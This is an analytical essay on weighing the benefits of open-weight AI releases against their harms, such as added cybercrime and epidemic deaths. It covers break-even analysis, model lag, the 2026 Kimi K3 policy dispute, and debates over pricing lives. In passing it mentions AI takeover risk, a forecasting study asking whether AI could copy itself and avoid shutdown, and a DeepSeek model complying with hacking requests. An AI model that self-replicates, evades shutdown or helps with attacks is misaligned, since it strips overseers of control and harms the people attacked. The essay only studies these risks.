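Even estimates of separate harms are hard to add. Righetti's estimate of 12,000 deaths is the difference between two medians, but adding expected damages requires averages, which extreme cases can push far above the medians. Multiplying the central increase in probability, 0.9 percentage points, by 2.5 million deaths gives 22,500 deaths.

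Transfers cause another inconsistency. The cybercrime figures include stolen money as a full loss, while a cost-benefit analyst would exclude most of the $24.8 billion from the gains because closed companies would lose it. An analyst who combines the two should state this difference in treatment.

Anterola and colleagues tried to measure the expected harm from two kinds of misuse, cybercrime and biological attacks, but did not produce a combined total. They estimated cybercrime in dollars and chose casualties as the unit for biological attacks, but gave no figures for the number of attacks or the deaths from each because they found the evidence too limited.

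An analyst can at least use the same comparison case for every row. Suppose the alternative to publishing a model is a public service with strong safety filters, and no equal open model exists. Publishing the weights would then add $96.5 billion a year in cybercrime, based on Anterola and colleagues' figures. If the filters would have prevented three-quarters of Righetti's 12,000 deaths, publishing would also add 9,000 deaths, worth about $79 billion at his $8.75 million each. Subtracting $1.23 billion, the upper limit on benefits in Nagle and Yue's second estimate, leaves a net loss of about $174 billion a year.

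This total uses a consistent comparison case, but its benefit side is very incomplete. Tse and colleagues list four kinds of benefit from open weights: outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption and innovation, and a broader spread of power. The $1.23 billion covers only part of the benefit from wider adoption and innovation. The harm side is also incomplete, and its largest number is based on the assumption that cybercrime damage doubles when weights are public.

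Takeover risk would outweigh all of these numbers if it were included. At $8.75 million per death, a loss of $174 billion is equivalent to about 20,000 deaths. On Greenblatt's figures, lowering the chance of takeover by 0.0004 percentage points would cancel a year of that loss, and raising it by the same amount would double the loss.

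## How the result moves with its assumptions

Changing a single input can turn the estimated net benefit of an open release into a net loss. The model below is illustrative. The sizes of its inputs come from estimates that use different comparison cases, so its totals do not describe any real release.

**Net benefit a year = B − (s − 1) × C − f × D**

B is the benefit of openness, set at $25 billion, about equal to Nagle and Yue's missed savings. C is $67.9 billion, the yearly cybercrime damage that Anterola and colleagues estimate for a powerful model sold as a public service. The exposure multiplier is s, so (s − 1) × C is the damage that opening the weights adds. D is $100 billion, the value Righetti puts on the epidemic deaths that capable AI could add. The fraction f is the share of D that occurs only because the weights are open.

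| Multiplier (s) | Epidemic share (f) | Calculation, $ billion | Net benefit, $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10% | 25 − 6.8 − 10 | +8 |
| 2 | 10% | 25 − 67.9 − 10 | −53 |
| 1.1 | 50% | 25 − 6.8 − 50 | −32 |

The value s = 1.1 represents the view that criminals can already get nearly everything they need from closed services, though nobody has proposed it as an estimate. The multiplier of 2 comes from Anterola and colleagues.

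If no equal open model exists, f is the share of the epidemic deaths that a closed service's safeguards would prevent. An open release therefore looks worse when closed services have better safeguards.

Other policies also affect f, so a law on DNA orders could determine whether publishing an AI model is worthwhile. In the earlier DNA screening example, which used some invented numbers, closed weights prevented 36% of the total risk if no country required screening and 16% if major economies did. With s at 1.1, publishing then loses $18 billion a year without screening laws and gains $2 billion a year with them.

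### Which inputs change the sign

The next table starts from the case with a gain of $8.2 billion and changes one input at a time. The low value of B is the most that Nagle and Yue think users would have lost without open models. The range for C reflects uncertainty about what cybercrime costs now, and the range for D reflects different dollar values assigned to a death.

| Input changed | Range | Net benefit, $ billion a year | Where the sign changes |
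|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of openness (B) | $1.2 billion to $40 billion | −15.6 to +23.2 | $16.8 billion |
| Multiplier (s) | 1 to 2 | +15.0 to −52.9 | 1.22 |
| Cyber damage (C) | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion | +13.6 to +1.4 | Not in this range |
| Epidemic share (f) | 0% to 75% | +18.2 to −56.8 | 18% |
| Epidemic damage (D) | $16 billion to $170 billion | +16.6 to +1.2 | Not in this range |

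Most published research is about C and D, which do not change the sign of the result here. Surveys of victims support C, and data on natural pandemics support part of D, though the evidence on attackers' skills and intentions is weak.

There is good market data for B, but it measures missed savings, not the marginal benefit of openness. The evidence on s and f is much worse. Nobody has measured f, and Anterola and colleagues cite no evidence for their multipliers, even though they list them among the most important inputs because the multipliers determine the verdict on a release.

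Some tests provide evidence on parts of s. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) also reports that one long attempt at a simulated intrusion cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 71 with DeepSeek, although each attempt would make less progress. Converting this cost difference into a multiplier would require knowing how often cost stops criminals.

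Changing one input at a time can also hide how inputs interact. C has little effect when s is 1.1, because the model multiplies it by only 0.1. But when s is 2, lowering C to $13.6 billion turns the $53 billion loss into a $1.4 billion gain.

### Break-even analysis

When nobody can estimate an input, an analyst can calculate the value at which benefits equal harms and ask whether the true value is likely to be higher or lower. For the epidemic share, the break-even value is:

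**f = (B − (s − 1) × C) ÷ D = (25 − 6.8) ÷ 100 ≈ 18%**

The US Department of Homeland Security often uses this method for counter-terrorism rules, because it knows what a rule will cost but not how likely an attack is. John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, used it to criticize the department's spending. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), they examined the $75 billion a year by which they estimated US spending on domestic security had grown since the attacks of September 11, 2001. They assumed that the extra spending cut the risk by 45% and that a typical attack, such as the failed car bombing in Times Square in 2010, would cost $100 million:

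**$75 billion ÷ (0.45 × $100 million) ≈ 1,667 attacks a year**

The spending would break even only if terrorists would otherwise carry out more than four such attacks a day, which is clearly too many even without a precise estimate of the threat. But the result depends on the size of the attack. If each one cost $100 billion, preventing fewer than two a year would be enough.

By the same approach, the break-even value of 18% corresponds to about 2,200 of Righetti's 12,000 added deaths a year, or one epidemic that kills 2.5 million people roughly every 1,100 years. Open weights would fail the test if they caused such epidemics more often than that. The interval is about 2,100 years at an f of 10% and about 400 years at 50%. No historical record could show which of these intervals is right, so the break-even value is much less decisive here than it was for Mueller and Stewart.

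It also moves with the other inputs:

| Multiplier (s) | Break-even epidemic share |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 25% |
| 1.1 | 18% |
| 1.2 | 11% |
| 1.3 | 5% |
| 1.37 or more | None |

If the multiplier exceeds 1.37, added cybercrime cancels the whole $25 billion, and publishing loses money even if it never causes an epidemic. Valuing each death at $1.3 million reduces D to $16 billion, and the harms then cannot outweigh the benefits at any value of f when s is 1.1.

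Anterola and colleagues use the method to set a target for safeguards. They calculate that a restricted service would have to cut criminals' exposure to about 1.5% of the public service's level to bring the damage below $1 billion a year. A company could test whether its identity checks and monitoring meet that target, which is more practical than arguing about the $67.9 billion estimate.

### If an equal open model is coming anyway

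The calculation so far counts a full year of effects. If someone else would publish an equivalent model in four months, the release adds only four months of benefits and harm. Each total falls to a third, so the $8.2 billion gain becomes about $2.7 billion and the $53 billion loss becomes about $18 billion. The sign of the result stays the same as long as benefits and harm shrink by the same proportion.

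Researchers estimate the delay by measuring how long open models take to match the scores of the best closed ones. In July 2026, AISI put this lag at four to seven months for cyber abilities, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older. On a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model nearly seven months older.

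*Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, gives an average lag in general ability of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its figure is close to Epoch's. The newest estimate is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which put the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3 and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

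The estimated lag of open models can double depending on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzes 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. This difference may arise partly because developers of open models train on material that resembles the public tests. Outside companies that host open models for private testing may also slightly degrade their performance, which would overstate the private gap.

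All these studies are retrospective. The LessWrong analysis measures the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open model matching it. OpenAI's o1-preview reached several scores in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 matched 4.3 months later. But the method leaves out any score that no open model has reached yet, and a company deciding whether to publish its best model needs to know how long those gaps will last. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would soon match the large jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Moonshot AI's open Kimi K3 was still well below the newest closed models that July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview soon afterward.

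The lag is also the wrong measure for a company whose model is behind the closed frontier. If such a company keeps its model closed, users and criminals wait until the next open developer reaches the same level, which could take only weeks.

The two sides may not shrink equally, because the lag differs between abilities. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. Suppose the benefits depend on general ability, with a lag of four months, and both harms depend on abilities with a lag of seven. The seven-month lag for biology is a guess. Publishing then brings forward four months of benefits but seven months of harm:

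**(25 × 4/12) − (6.8 × 7/12) − (10 × 7/12) ≈ −$1.5 billion**

The yearly gain of $8.2 billion has become a small loss, although none of the yearly amounts has changed.

The result also depends on how quickly people put the model to use. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, during which defenders can use closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get equal abilities without safeguards. Early publication shortens that time. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. A company using the same model to save money may need months to rebuild its software around it. Much of the harm could therefore come early, while much of the benefit comes only after an equal open model would have arrived anyway.

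### Medians and means

The $100 billion figure for epidemics is probably too low for this model, because it is based on medians, and expected damage has to be calculated from means. Righetti's summary chart shows the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of his simulations, and the estimate of 14,000 deaths a year with capable AI is the 50th percentile. His published range can be used to estimate how much higher the mean is.

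Righetti's 90% range runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. Its top is 22 times the median, while its bottom is about one-twelfth of it. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the number follows a bell curve, is a common choice for quantities this skewed, and Righetti uses it for many of his inputs. The spread of a lognormal, σ, follows from the two ends of the range:

**σ = ln(305,000 ÷ 1,200) ÷ 3.29 ≈ 1.68**

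**Mean ÷ median = e^(σ²/2) ≈ 4.1**

The 3.29 is the width, in standard deviations, of the middle 90% of a bell curve. With a median of 14,000, the mean is about 58,000 deaths a year. A lognormal fitted only to the ends of the range has a median of about 19,000 and a mean of about 79,000, so 58,000 is the more cautious figure.

The same calculation raises the estimate of deaths without the new AI abilities from 2,000 a year to about 8,000. The increase due to AI rises from 12,000 deaths a year to roughly 50,000. At Righetti's $8.75 million per death, D rises from about $100 billion to about $435 billion. The break-even epidemic share falls from 18% to 4%, and the gain of $8 billion becomes a loss of $25 billion.

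This correction is right in principle, but it depends on the part of the distribution with the least evidence. In the fitted curve, the worst 5% of possibilities account for just over half of the mean. In those cases, far more people can make a virus than Righetti expects, or more of them want to, or the epidemics are much deadlier. A forecaster who reconsidered the top of the range and lowered it from 305,000 to 150,000 would cut the mean by about a third without changing the median.

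Skewness matters much less for cybercrime. A lognormal fitted to the range of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year has a mean only 28% above its median.

### Simulating many assumptions at once

Righetti's range comes from a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picked a random value for each input from the range he considered plausible, calculated the result, and repeated this 100,000 times. The results show how often each outcome occurs given those input ranges.

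A small version can be done by hand. If B is equally likely to be $10 billion or $40 billion, s to be 1.1 or 2, and f to be 10% or 50%, there are eight equally likely combinations. Publishing produces a gain in only one of them, of $23 billion, and the average result across all eight is a loss of $42 billion.

This assumes that s and f vary independently. They may not, since weak safeguards on closed models would make both low. If s and f are always both low or both high, publishing produces a gain in one of four combinations instead of one of eight. The average loss is still $42 billion, because the model adds the two harms together.

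Righetti multiplies his inputs, so correlations between them can also change the average. In his simulations, raising only the share of science graduates who can make a virus, to 10%, leaves the result below 10,000 deaths a year. Raising only the share willing to try, to one in a million, leaves it below 33,000. Making both changes gives more than 100,000. If people are more likely to attempt an attack once AI makes it easier, treating ability and willingness as unrelated could badly understate the risk.

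Stewart and Mueller combined simulation with break-even analysis in a 2011 study of full-body scanners at US airports. The scanners would cost $1.2 billion a year. The study assumed that bombing an airliner would cause losses of $2 billion to $50 billion and that the scanners would cut the risk by 5% to 10%. On average, they would break even if terrorists would otherwise attempt more than one bombing every two years. But policymakers could be 90% certain that the scanners were worth their cost only if there would otherwise be 1.6 to 3.3 attempts a year. How certain policymakers want to be can therefore matter more than the central estimate.

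Simulation cannot improve the ranges it starts from. Among the 11 people who reviewed Righetti's model, the typical range spanned a factor of ten for the number of capable attackers, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths. Righetti also notes that analysts of nuclear terrorism have reached very different conclusions with similar models. The small example uses invented ranges for s and f, so its one-in-eight chance of a gain is no better supported than those ranges.

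### What better information is worth

More research is worth paying for only if it could change a decision. Suppose f is 10%, and s is equally likely to be 1.1 or 2. Publishing would cost society an average of $22 billion a year, so the developer should keep the model closed. If the developer learned s first, it would publish only if s were 1.1, and society would then gain $8.2 billion a year. That would happen half the time, so knowing s is worth an average of $4.1 billion a year to society.

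By contrast, suppose everyone knows that s is 1.1 but C could be anywhere between $13.6 billion and $135.8 billion. The developer should publish at either end of the range, so a better estimate of C would not change this decision. Governments may still need one for other purposes, such as setting police budgets.

A study that is sometimes wrong is worth less than one that is always right, and may be worth nothing. If a study of s is right 80% of the time, a favorable result still leaves a 20% chance of losing $53 billion, so the developer should keep the model closed whatever the study finds. The study is useful only if it is right more than about 87% of the time. At 95%, it is worth about $2.6 billion a year.

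Given these numbers, measuring how people misuse open and closed models would be more useful than refining the estimated cost of cybercrime. Measuring s means using the safeguard tests and police records described earlier. For f, the most useful evidence would be tests of how well closed models' safeguards stop people seeking help with biological weapons.

The timing of research also matters, because a developer can publish later but cannot take a model back. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that this gives waiting a value of its own. Suppose there is a 90% chance that s is 1.1 and a 10% chance that it is 2. Publishing now has an average gain of $2.1 billion over a year. If a three-month study could settle the question, the developer would then publish with 90% probability and gain nine months of benefits:

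**0.9 × $8.2 billion × 9/12 ≈ $5.5 billion**

Waiting is better, even though publishing immediately has a positive expected value. Waiting would not be better if the model became obsolete within three months, or if the study never produced a conclusive result.

### When extreme outcomes dominate

If an analyst keeps adding worse and less likely disasters to an estimate of expected cost, the total levels off only if their probability falls fast enough to offset their growing cost. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman raised this problem for climate policy in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009).

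Weitzman argued that people have too little experience of extreme warming to know how unlikely it is. That ignorance produces a fat tail, in which the probability of ever larger disasters falls slowly. He combined this with a standard assumption in economics, that losing a dollar hurts more the poorer people are, without limit as their consumption approaches zero. The expected loss then becomes infinite, a result he called the "dismal theorem", which implies that society should give up almost everything to reduce the risk slightly.

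Weitzman accepted that the loss must have some limit and did not recommend unlimited spending, but he showed that the result can depend mainly on where the analyst sets that limit. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can look precise only because it leaves out the extreme cases or assumes they are very unlikely.

The same thing can happen with epidemics. Suppose every epidemic in a tally kills at least 10,000 people, and the chance of exceeding a given death toll halves each time the toll quadruples. Only 1% of epidemics would then kill more than 100 million people. If the analyst caps the toll at 100 million, the average is about 2 million. If the cap is the world's population, the average is about 18 million. In the illustrative model, this change would raise D from $100 billion to about $910 billion and lower the break-even epidemic share from 18% to 2%.

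The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under narrow conditions. The tail has to be fat enough, and people have to be willing to pay without limit to avoid even the tiniest chance of ruin. Their behavior suggests that they aren't, since societies spend modest sums on tracking asteroids, for example, although one could kill everybody. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus also argued that a climate catastrophe would require several things to go wrong together, including governments failing to respond as the evidence came in.

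That last argument applies only partly to open models, because governments cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. They can still respond to an epidemic with vaccines and travel restrictions, and they can tighten DNA screening after a first attack.

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), the MIT economist Robert Pindyck objected to the assumption of unlimited loss. He argued that even the end of humanity should count as a very large but finite loss, which makes the expected loss finite even if the tail is fat. He also showed that a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one, because it may make moderately bad outcomes more likely. An analyst therefore can't determine how much spending a risk justifies just by showing that it has a fat tail.

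In later work with Ian Martin, Pindyck pointed out that society faces many possible catastrophes at once. Each might seem worth a large share of world income to prevent, but money and political effort spent on one are not available for the others. It is therefore misleading to assess the risk of epidemics from open models without also considering natural pandemics, nuclear war and AI takeover.

Pindyck's limit makes the total finite, but the analyst still has to choose it. In the epidemic example, the average grows ninefold when the limit rises from 100 million deaths to the world's population, the highest possible toll. An analyst can at least report the results for several limits. Readers need to know if publishing is worthwhile only when the tally leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people.

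## Why the totals persuade few people

In the summer of 2026, the US government considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. Companies, investors and think tanks argued in public about what the country would gain or lose. Several of the estimates described above already existed, but none of the main statements in the dispute included a net total of harms and benefits, and there is no public sign that officials used one.

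### The dispute over Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27. The model scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost much less than comparable American models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. US officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, which means training a model on its outputs. Moonshot denied it.

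The Trump administration had already considered several restrictions in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026):

- putting Chinese developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would effectively cut off US access without a license
- issuing an official advisory to discourage American companies from using Chinese models
- letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
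- using the department's supply-chain powers against Chinese open models

Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped all four, but Kimi K3 revived the idea. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation, adds that senior officials discussed imposing sanctions and barring American cloud companies from doing business with the developers. A White House official called reports of a ban "baseless speculation".

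The administration backed off after the industry objected. In August it settled on a voluntary framework that lets companies submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework, by its own terms, does not restrict open models after release, and that it left the question of Chinese models unresolved. By mid-October, the government had not put developers on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026), although Congress was considering bills to keep Chinese models out of federal agencies and the military. On November 16, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The rule makes future models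 harder to train but leaves the published ones available.

Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI also signed, argues that open models widen access to AI, increase competition and give customers more control. It accepts that they carry "real and distinct risks" but says defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* reports that nearly 200 startups wrote separately to the administration, and that one founder predicted a ban would instantly kill hundreds of companies. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) compares a ban to US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices and less innovation.

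Anthropic did not sign the letter. In a statement on Anthropic's website, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He supported tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. He disputed the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wrote that a model might help someone make a biological weapon quickly, while a defense would take years. But The New York Times reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals.

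### How the dollar figures were used

The estimates that did appear covered only benefits. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, was published in April, before Kimi K3. It cites the $8.8 trillion estimate for open-source software and the $25 billion that users could have saved by switching to open models, but gives no figure for harm. It also quotes the Biden administration's reason for exempting open weights from an export rule, which was that the benefits "currently outweigh the risks".

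After Kimi K3 came out, the American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* cited the $24.8 billion version of the savings figure, again with nothing about harms. It accurately describes the figure as what a shift to open models could have saved, but uses it to support keeping open models available, which requires an estimate of what users would lose without them. Nagle and Yue's paper has such an estimate, at most $1.23 billion for 2025, but the American Action Forum does not mention it. The loss would have been larger by July 2026, because companies were using open models much more. AT&T, for example, was using them for about a quarter of its AI work.

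Participants also compared prices, with very different results. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) gave a saving of "up to 50 times", while the think tank CEPA put the price of Kimi K3 at half that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Before switching costs, a company spending $100,000 a year on a closed model would save up to $98,000 in the first case and $50,000 in the second.

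Some officials described cheap Chinese models as a trade problem. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replied that claims that China sells AI below cost need evidence of underpricing, injury and likely effects, as in other trade cases. Even with that evidence, a cost-benefit analysis would count much of the injury as a transfer from American developers to their American customers.

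Moonshot was going to publish Kimi K3's weights whatever US officials did, so the main question in Washington was whether American companies could use the model. A tally of the release's costs and benefits would not have answered that question. Amodei pointed out that a ban on business use would do nothing about attackers, because they are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. Such a ban therefore could not be credited with preventing the $135.8 billion in cybercrime damage that Anterola and colleagues estimate for a powerful open model.

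The relevant harms were to the companies themselves, such as hidden flaws in code that a Chinese model writes for them. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write severely insecure code when a prompt touched on politically sensitive subjects. None of the statements estimated what American companies would lose by giving up Chinese models or what they would save in avoided breaches, so the figures here are invented. If the companies lost $2 billion a year and avoided $500 million a year in breaches, the ban would cost them a net $1.5 billion a year, regardless of how much damage criminals did with the same weights.

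### Disagreement about the inputs

People who disagree about AI's dangers may still disagree after studying each other's evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people who were skeptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned about it. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, and all the concerned participants were experts in relevant fields. They read each other's arguments, discussed them, and tried to identify events before 2030 that would change their minds.

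| Group | Median chance of catastrophe by 2100, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptics | 0.1% | 0.12% |

After two months, the concerned group's estimate was still more than 160 times the skeptics'. One of the most useful questions they found was whether evaluators would discover by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

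The groups agreed much more about the distant future. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights that the skeptics put the chance of AI severely harming humanity within 1,000 years at 30%, while the concerned group put it at 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how quickly AI would become dangerous and whether people would respond in time.

A difference this large can determine the result of a tally that includes AI takeover, as Greenblatt's does. If a catastrophe would kill everyone and its probability is 0.12%, as the skeptics estimate, release has to remove about 1% of that risk to offset one year's 100,000 deaths. At the concerned group's estimate of 20%, it has to remove only about 0.006%.

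The study was small and covered AI in general rather than open weights. The institute chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so people with milder views might have moved further. Still, the result fits *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyzed podcast interviews with prominent supporters and critics of AI and concluded that they differ mainly in their predictions and their ideas of cause and effect, rather than in their moral values. If so, better evidence should eventually help, even though two months of discussing the existing evidence did not.

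Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how researchers ask for them. In a survey the institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages and about 750,000 times lower when they answered as odds of "one in X". A reader who wants to reject a harm estimate based on such judgments can easily find a reason.

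### Who paid for the figures

Organizations with a stake in the debate produced or funded many of the best-known numbers.

| Estimate | Who produced or funded it |
|---|---|
| $8.8 trillion for open-source software | Academic economists, with sponsorship from the Linux Foundation |
| $24.8 billion in missed savings | Nagle, the Linux Foundation's chief economist, and Yue |
| Hermansen and Osborne's review of the benefits of open AI | The Linux Foundation, commissioned by Meta |
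| $500 billion for all cybercrime | GovAI, a nonprofit with large grants from Open Philanthropy |
| Survey forecasts of epidemics | The Forecasting Research Institute, also with large grants from Open Philanthropy |

The Linux Foundation, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz signed the industry's open letter. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, spends heavily on reducing risks from AI. Its co-founder Dustin Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, which sells closed models.

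The people arguing about a ban also had their own interests in the outcome. Forlini (2026) points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and that companies such as Replit build products on them. In Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players*, the investor Bill Gurley says nearly everyone in the AI economy has reason to prefer open models except Anthropic and OpenAI. Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow.

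Readers discount research because of who funded it, sometimes too much. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American physicians summaries of invented drug trials. The physicians were less willing to prescribe a drug if a company had funded the trial than if the government had, even when the trial was rigorous.

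A paper's funding source is a reason to check its estimates carefully, but it does not show what is wrong with them. The main weakness of the $8.8 trillion figure is its assumption about rebuilding, which readers can see without knowing who sponsored the paper. The same paper contains the $177 million estimate, which one meant only to please the Linux Foundation would probably have left out.

### Measured benefits and judged harms

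The benefits look more solid than the risks because researchers can observe what people pay for AI, but have to estimate how many people would attempt a biological attack. The American Action Forum calls the evidence on added risks "limited" and sometimes "speculative", and wants policymakers to weigh those risks against the "demonstrated benefits" of openness. Brookings says people who call for restrictions cite threats to national security "with little to no supporting evidence".

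The benefit and harm estimates differ less than they seem to, because both rest only partly on observed data. Nagle and Yue observed prices but simulated the savings and extrapolated them to the whole market. Fraud victims' losses are also real data, but the share attributable to open models is not.

People worried about harm can dismiss the benefits just as easily, by saying that the users would have bought a closed model. They also rely on evidence that isn't in dollars. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that in a CAISI test, a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. The test measured safeguards, and its refusal rates can't be subtracted from $24.8 billion.

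People who disagree about which side has to prove its case can read the same totals and reach opposite conclusions. Requiring measured harm before restricting a model favors release, since the worst harms can be measured only after they happen, while requiring proof of safety favors withholding, because no developer can prove that a model will never contribute to an epidemic.

### Objections to pricing lives

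The economist Frank Ackerman and the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling think cost-benefit analysis is the wrong way to make such decisions. In *Priceless* (2004), they argue that putting a dollar value on a life confuses a person's choice about her own risk with a government's decision about other people's deaths. A worker who accepts $1,000 for a slightly riskier job has agreed to a small risk to herself. When a government uses her choice to decide how many strangers may die, those strangers have not agreed to the risk and may receive none of the benefits.

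Critics of monetized cost-benefit analysis object to what it leaves out. Analysts can usually estimate what a safety rule costs, but some of what it protects, such as dignity or trust, has no price and often drops out of the total. The critics think the total looks objective but hides moral choices that the public should make openly. They would instead consider the costs and benefits together, each in its own units, and judge whether a policy is fair as well as useful.

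Experiments suggest that many people share this discomfort. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock et al., 2000) describes a study in which participants judged a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital $1 million. Participants thought worse of an administrator who deliberated for a long time, even if he then saved the boy. A company that publishes the number of deaths it expects from a release could face similar anger, even if it decides to keep the model closed.

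The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who headed the White House's regulatory review office from 2009 to 2012, replies that officials who refuse to name a price still make the trade-off. Suppose a government blocks a release worth $300 million because it expects the release to cause ten deaths. It has then valued preventing each death at $30 million or more. If it elsewhere rejects a safety measure that would save lives at $5 million each, it could have saved more people for the same money. Sunstein argues that officials are more likely to notice such inconsistencies if they write the numbers down.

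The two sides clashed over a rule about sexual abuse in American prisons. In 2012, the Justice Department estimated that new standards would cost about $470 million a year, and put a dollar value on preventing each case. At those values, the benefits would match the costs if the standards prevented about 1,700 of some 200,000 cases a year, less than 1%. Sunstein has used the rule as an example of helpful break-even analysis. Heinzerling attacked the department's analysis in *Cost-Benefit Jumps the Shark* (2012) for treating rape as something that could have a price.

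Sunstein is right that every decision about a release implies a trade-off, but this does not answer the point about consent, because a total can be positive even if the people who gain are all customers and the people who die are all bystanders. Sunstein accepts that officials may consider values they cannot price, and an executive order issued while he held the White House post lets agencies consider dignity and fairness. An analyst of open models could follow that order by listing, next to the total, who bears each harm.

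### Averaging savings with catastrophes

Other people accept monetary values but refuse to let everyday savings offset a small chance of disaster. Amodei describes two "nightmare scenarios", one about authoritarian governments and one about misuse and AI that escapes control, without estimating an average loss. He calls open models that lack dangerous capabilities a "public good". On this view, a model's economic benefits matter only if it passes safety tests.

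Nassim Taleb and colleagues (2014) defend a similar rule in *The Precautionary Principle*. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis does not apply to ruin, meaning a loss from which nobody can recover, because a society that keeps taking small risks of ruin will eventually be ruined. A 0.1% chance each year compounds to about 10% over a century and 63% over 1,000 years.

Humanity would recover from an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people, so the rule does not cover most of the biological harm in Righetti's estimate. It would cover an AI takeover, but it gives no answer there if publishing and withholding both carry some risk of ruin, as Greenblatt believes. Someone following the rule would still have to estimate which risk is greater.

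A tally can include a milder version of this objection by giving extra weight to deaths in a catastrophe. In the illustrative model with a multiplier of 1.1, publishing breaks even if 18% of the epidemic deaths happen only because the weights are open. Counting each of those deaths three times lowers the break-even share to 6%. This weighting can reflect the view that catastrophes are worse than the average implies, but not the view that no savings could justify the risk.

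### Do numbers change minds?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether cost-benefit totals for open-weight releases change people's opinions. The closest evidence comes from studies of other divisive subjects. The best known is *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, which Dan Kahan and colleagues first circulated in 2013.

Kahan and colleagues gave about 1,100 American adults a table of invented results. In one version, 223 people who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 people who did not use it got better and 21 got worse. This means 75% of users got better, compared with 84% of non-users, but many participants saw the large number 223 and concluded that the cream worked. People who were good with numbers were more likely to answer correctly.

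Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime, and this time their politics affected their answers. Among people who were poor with numbers, those whose side the table supported were about 25 percentage points more likely to read it correctly than those whose side it contradicted. Among people who were good with numbers, the gap was about 45 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people who are good with numbers use that skill selectively, checking the arithmetic when they dislike the easy answer.

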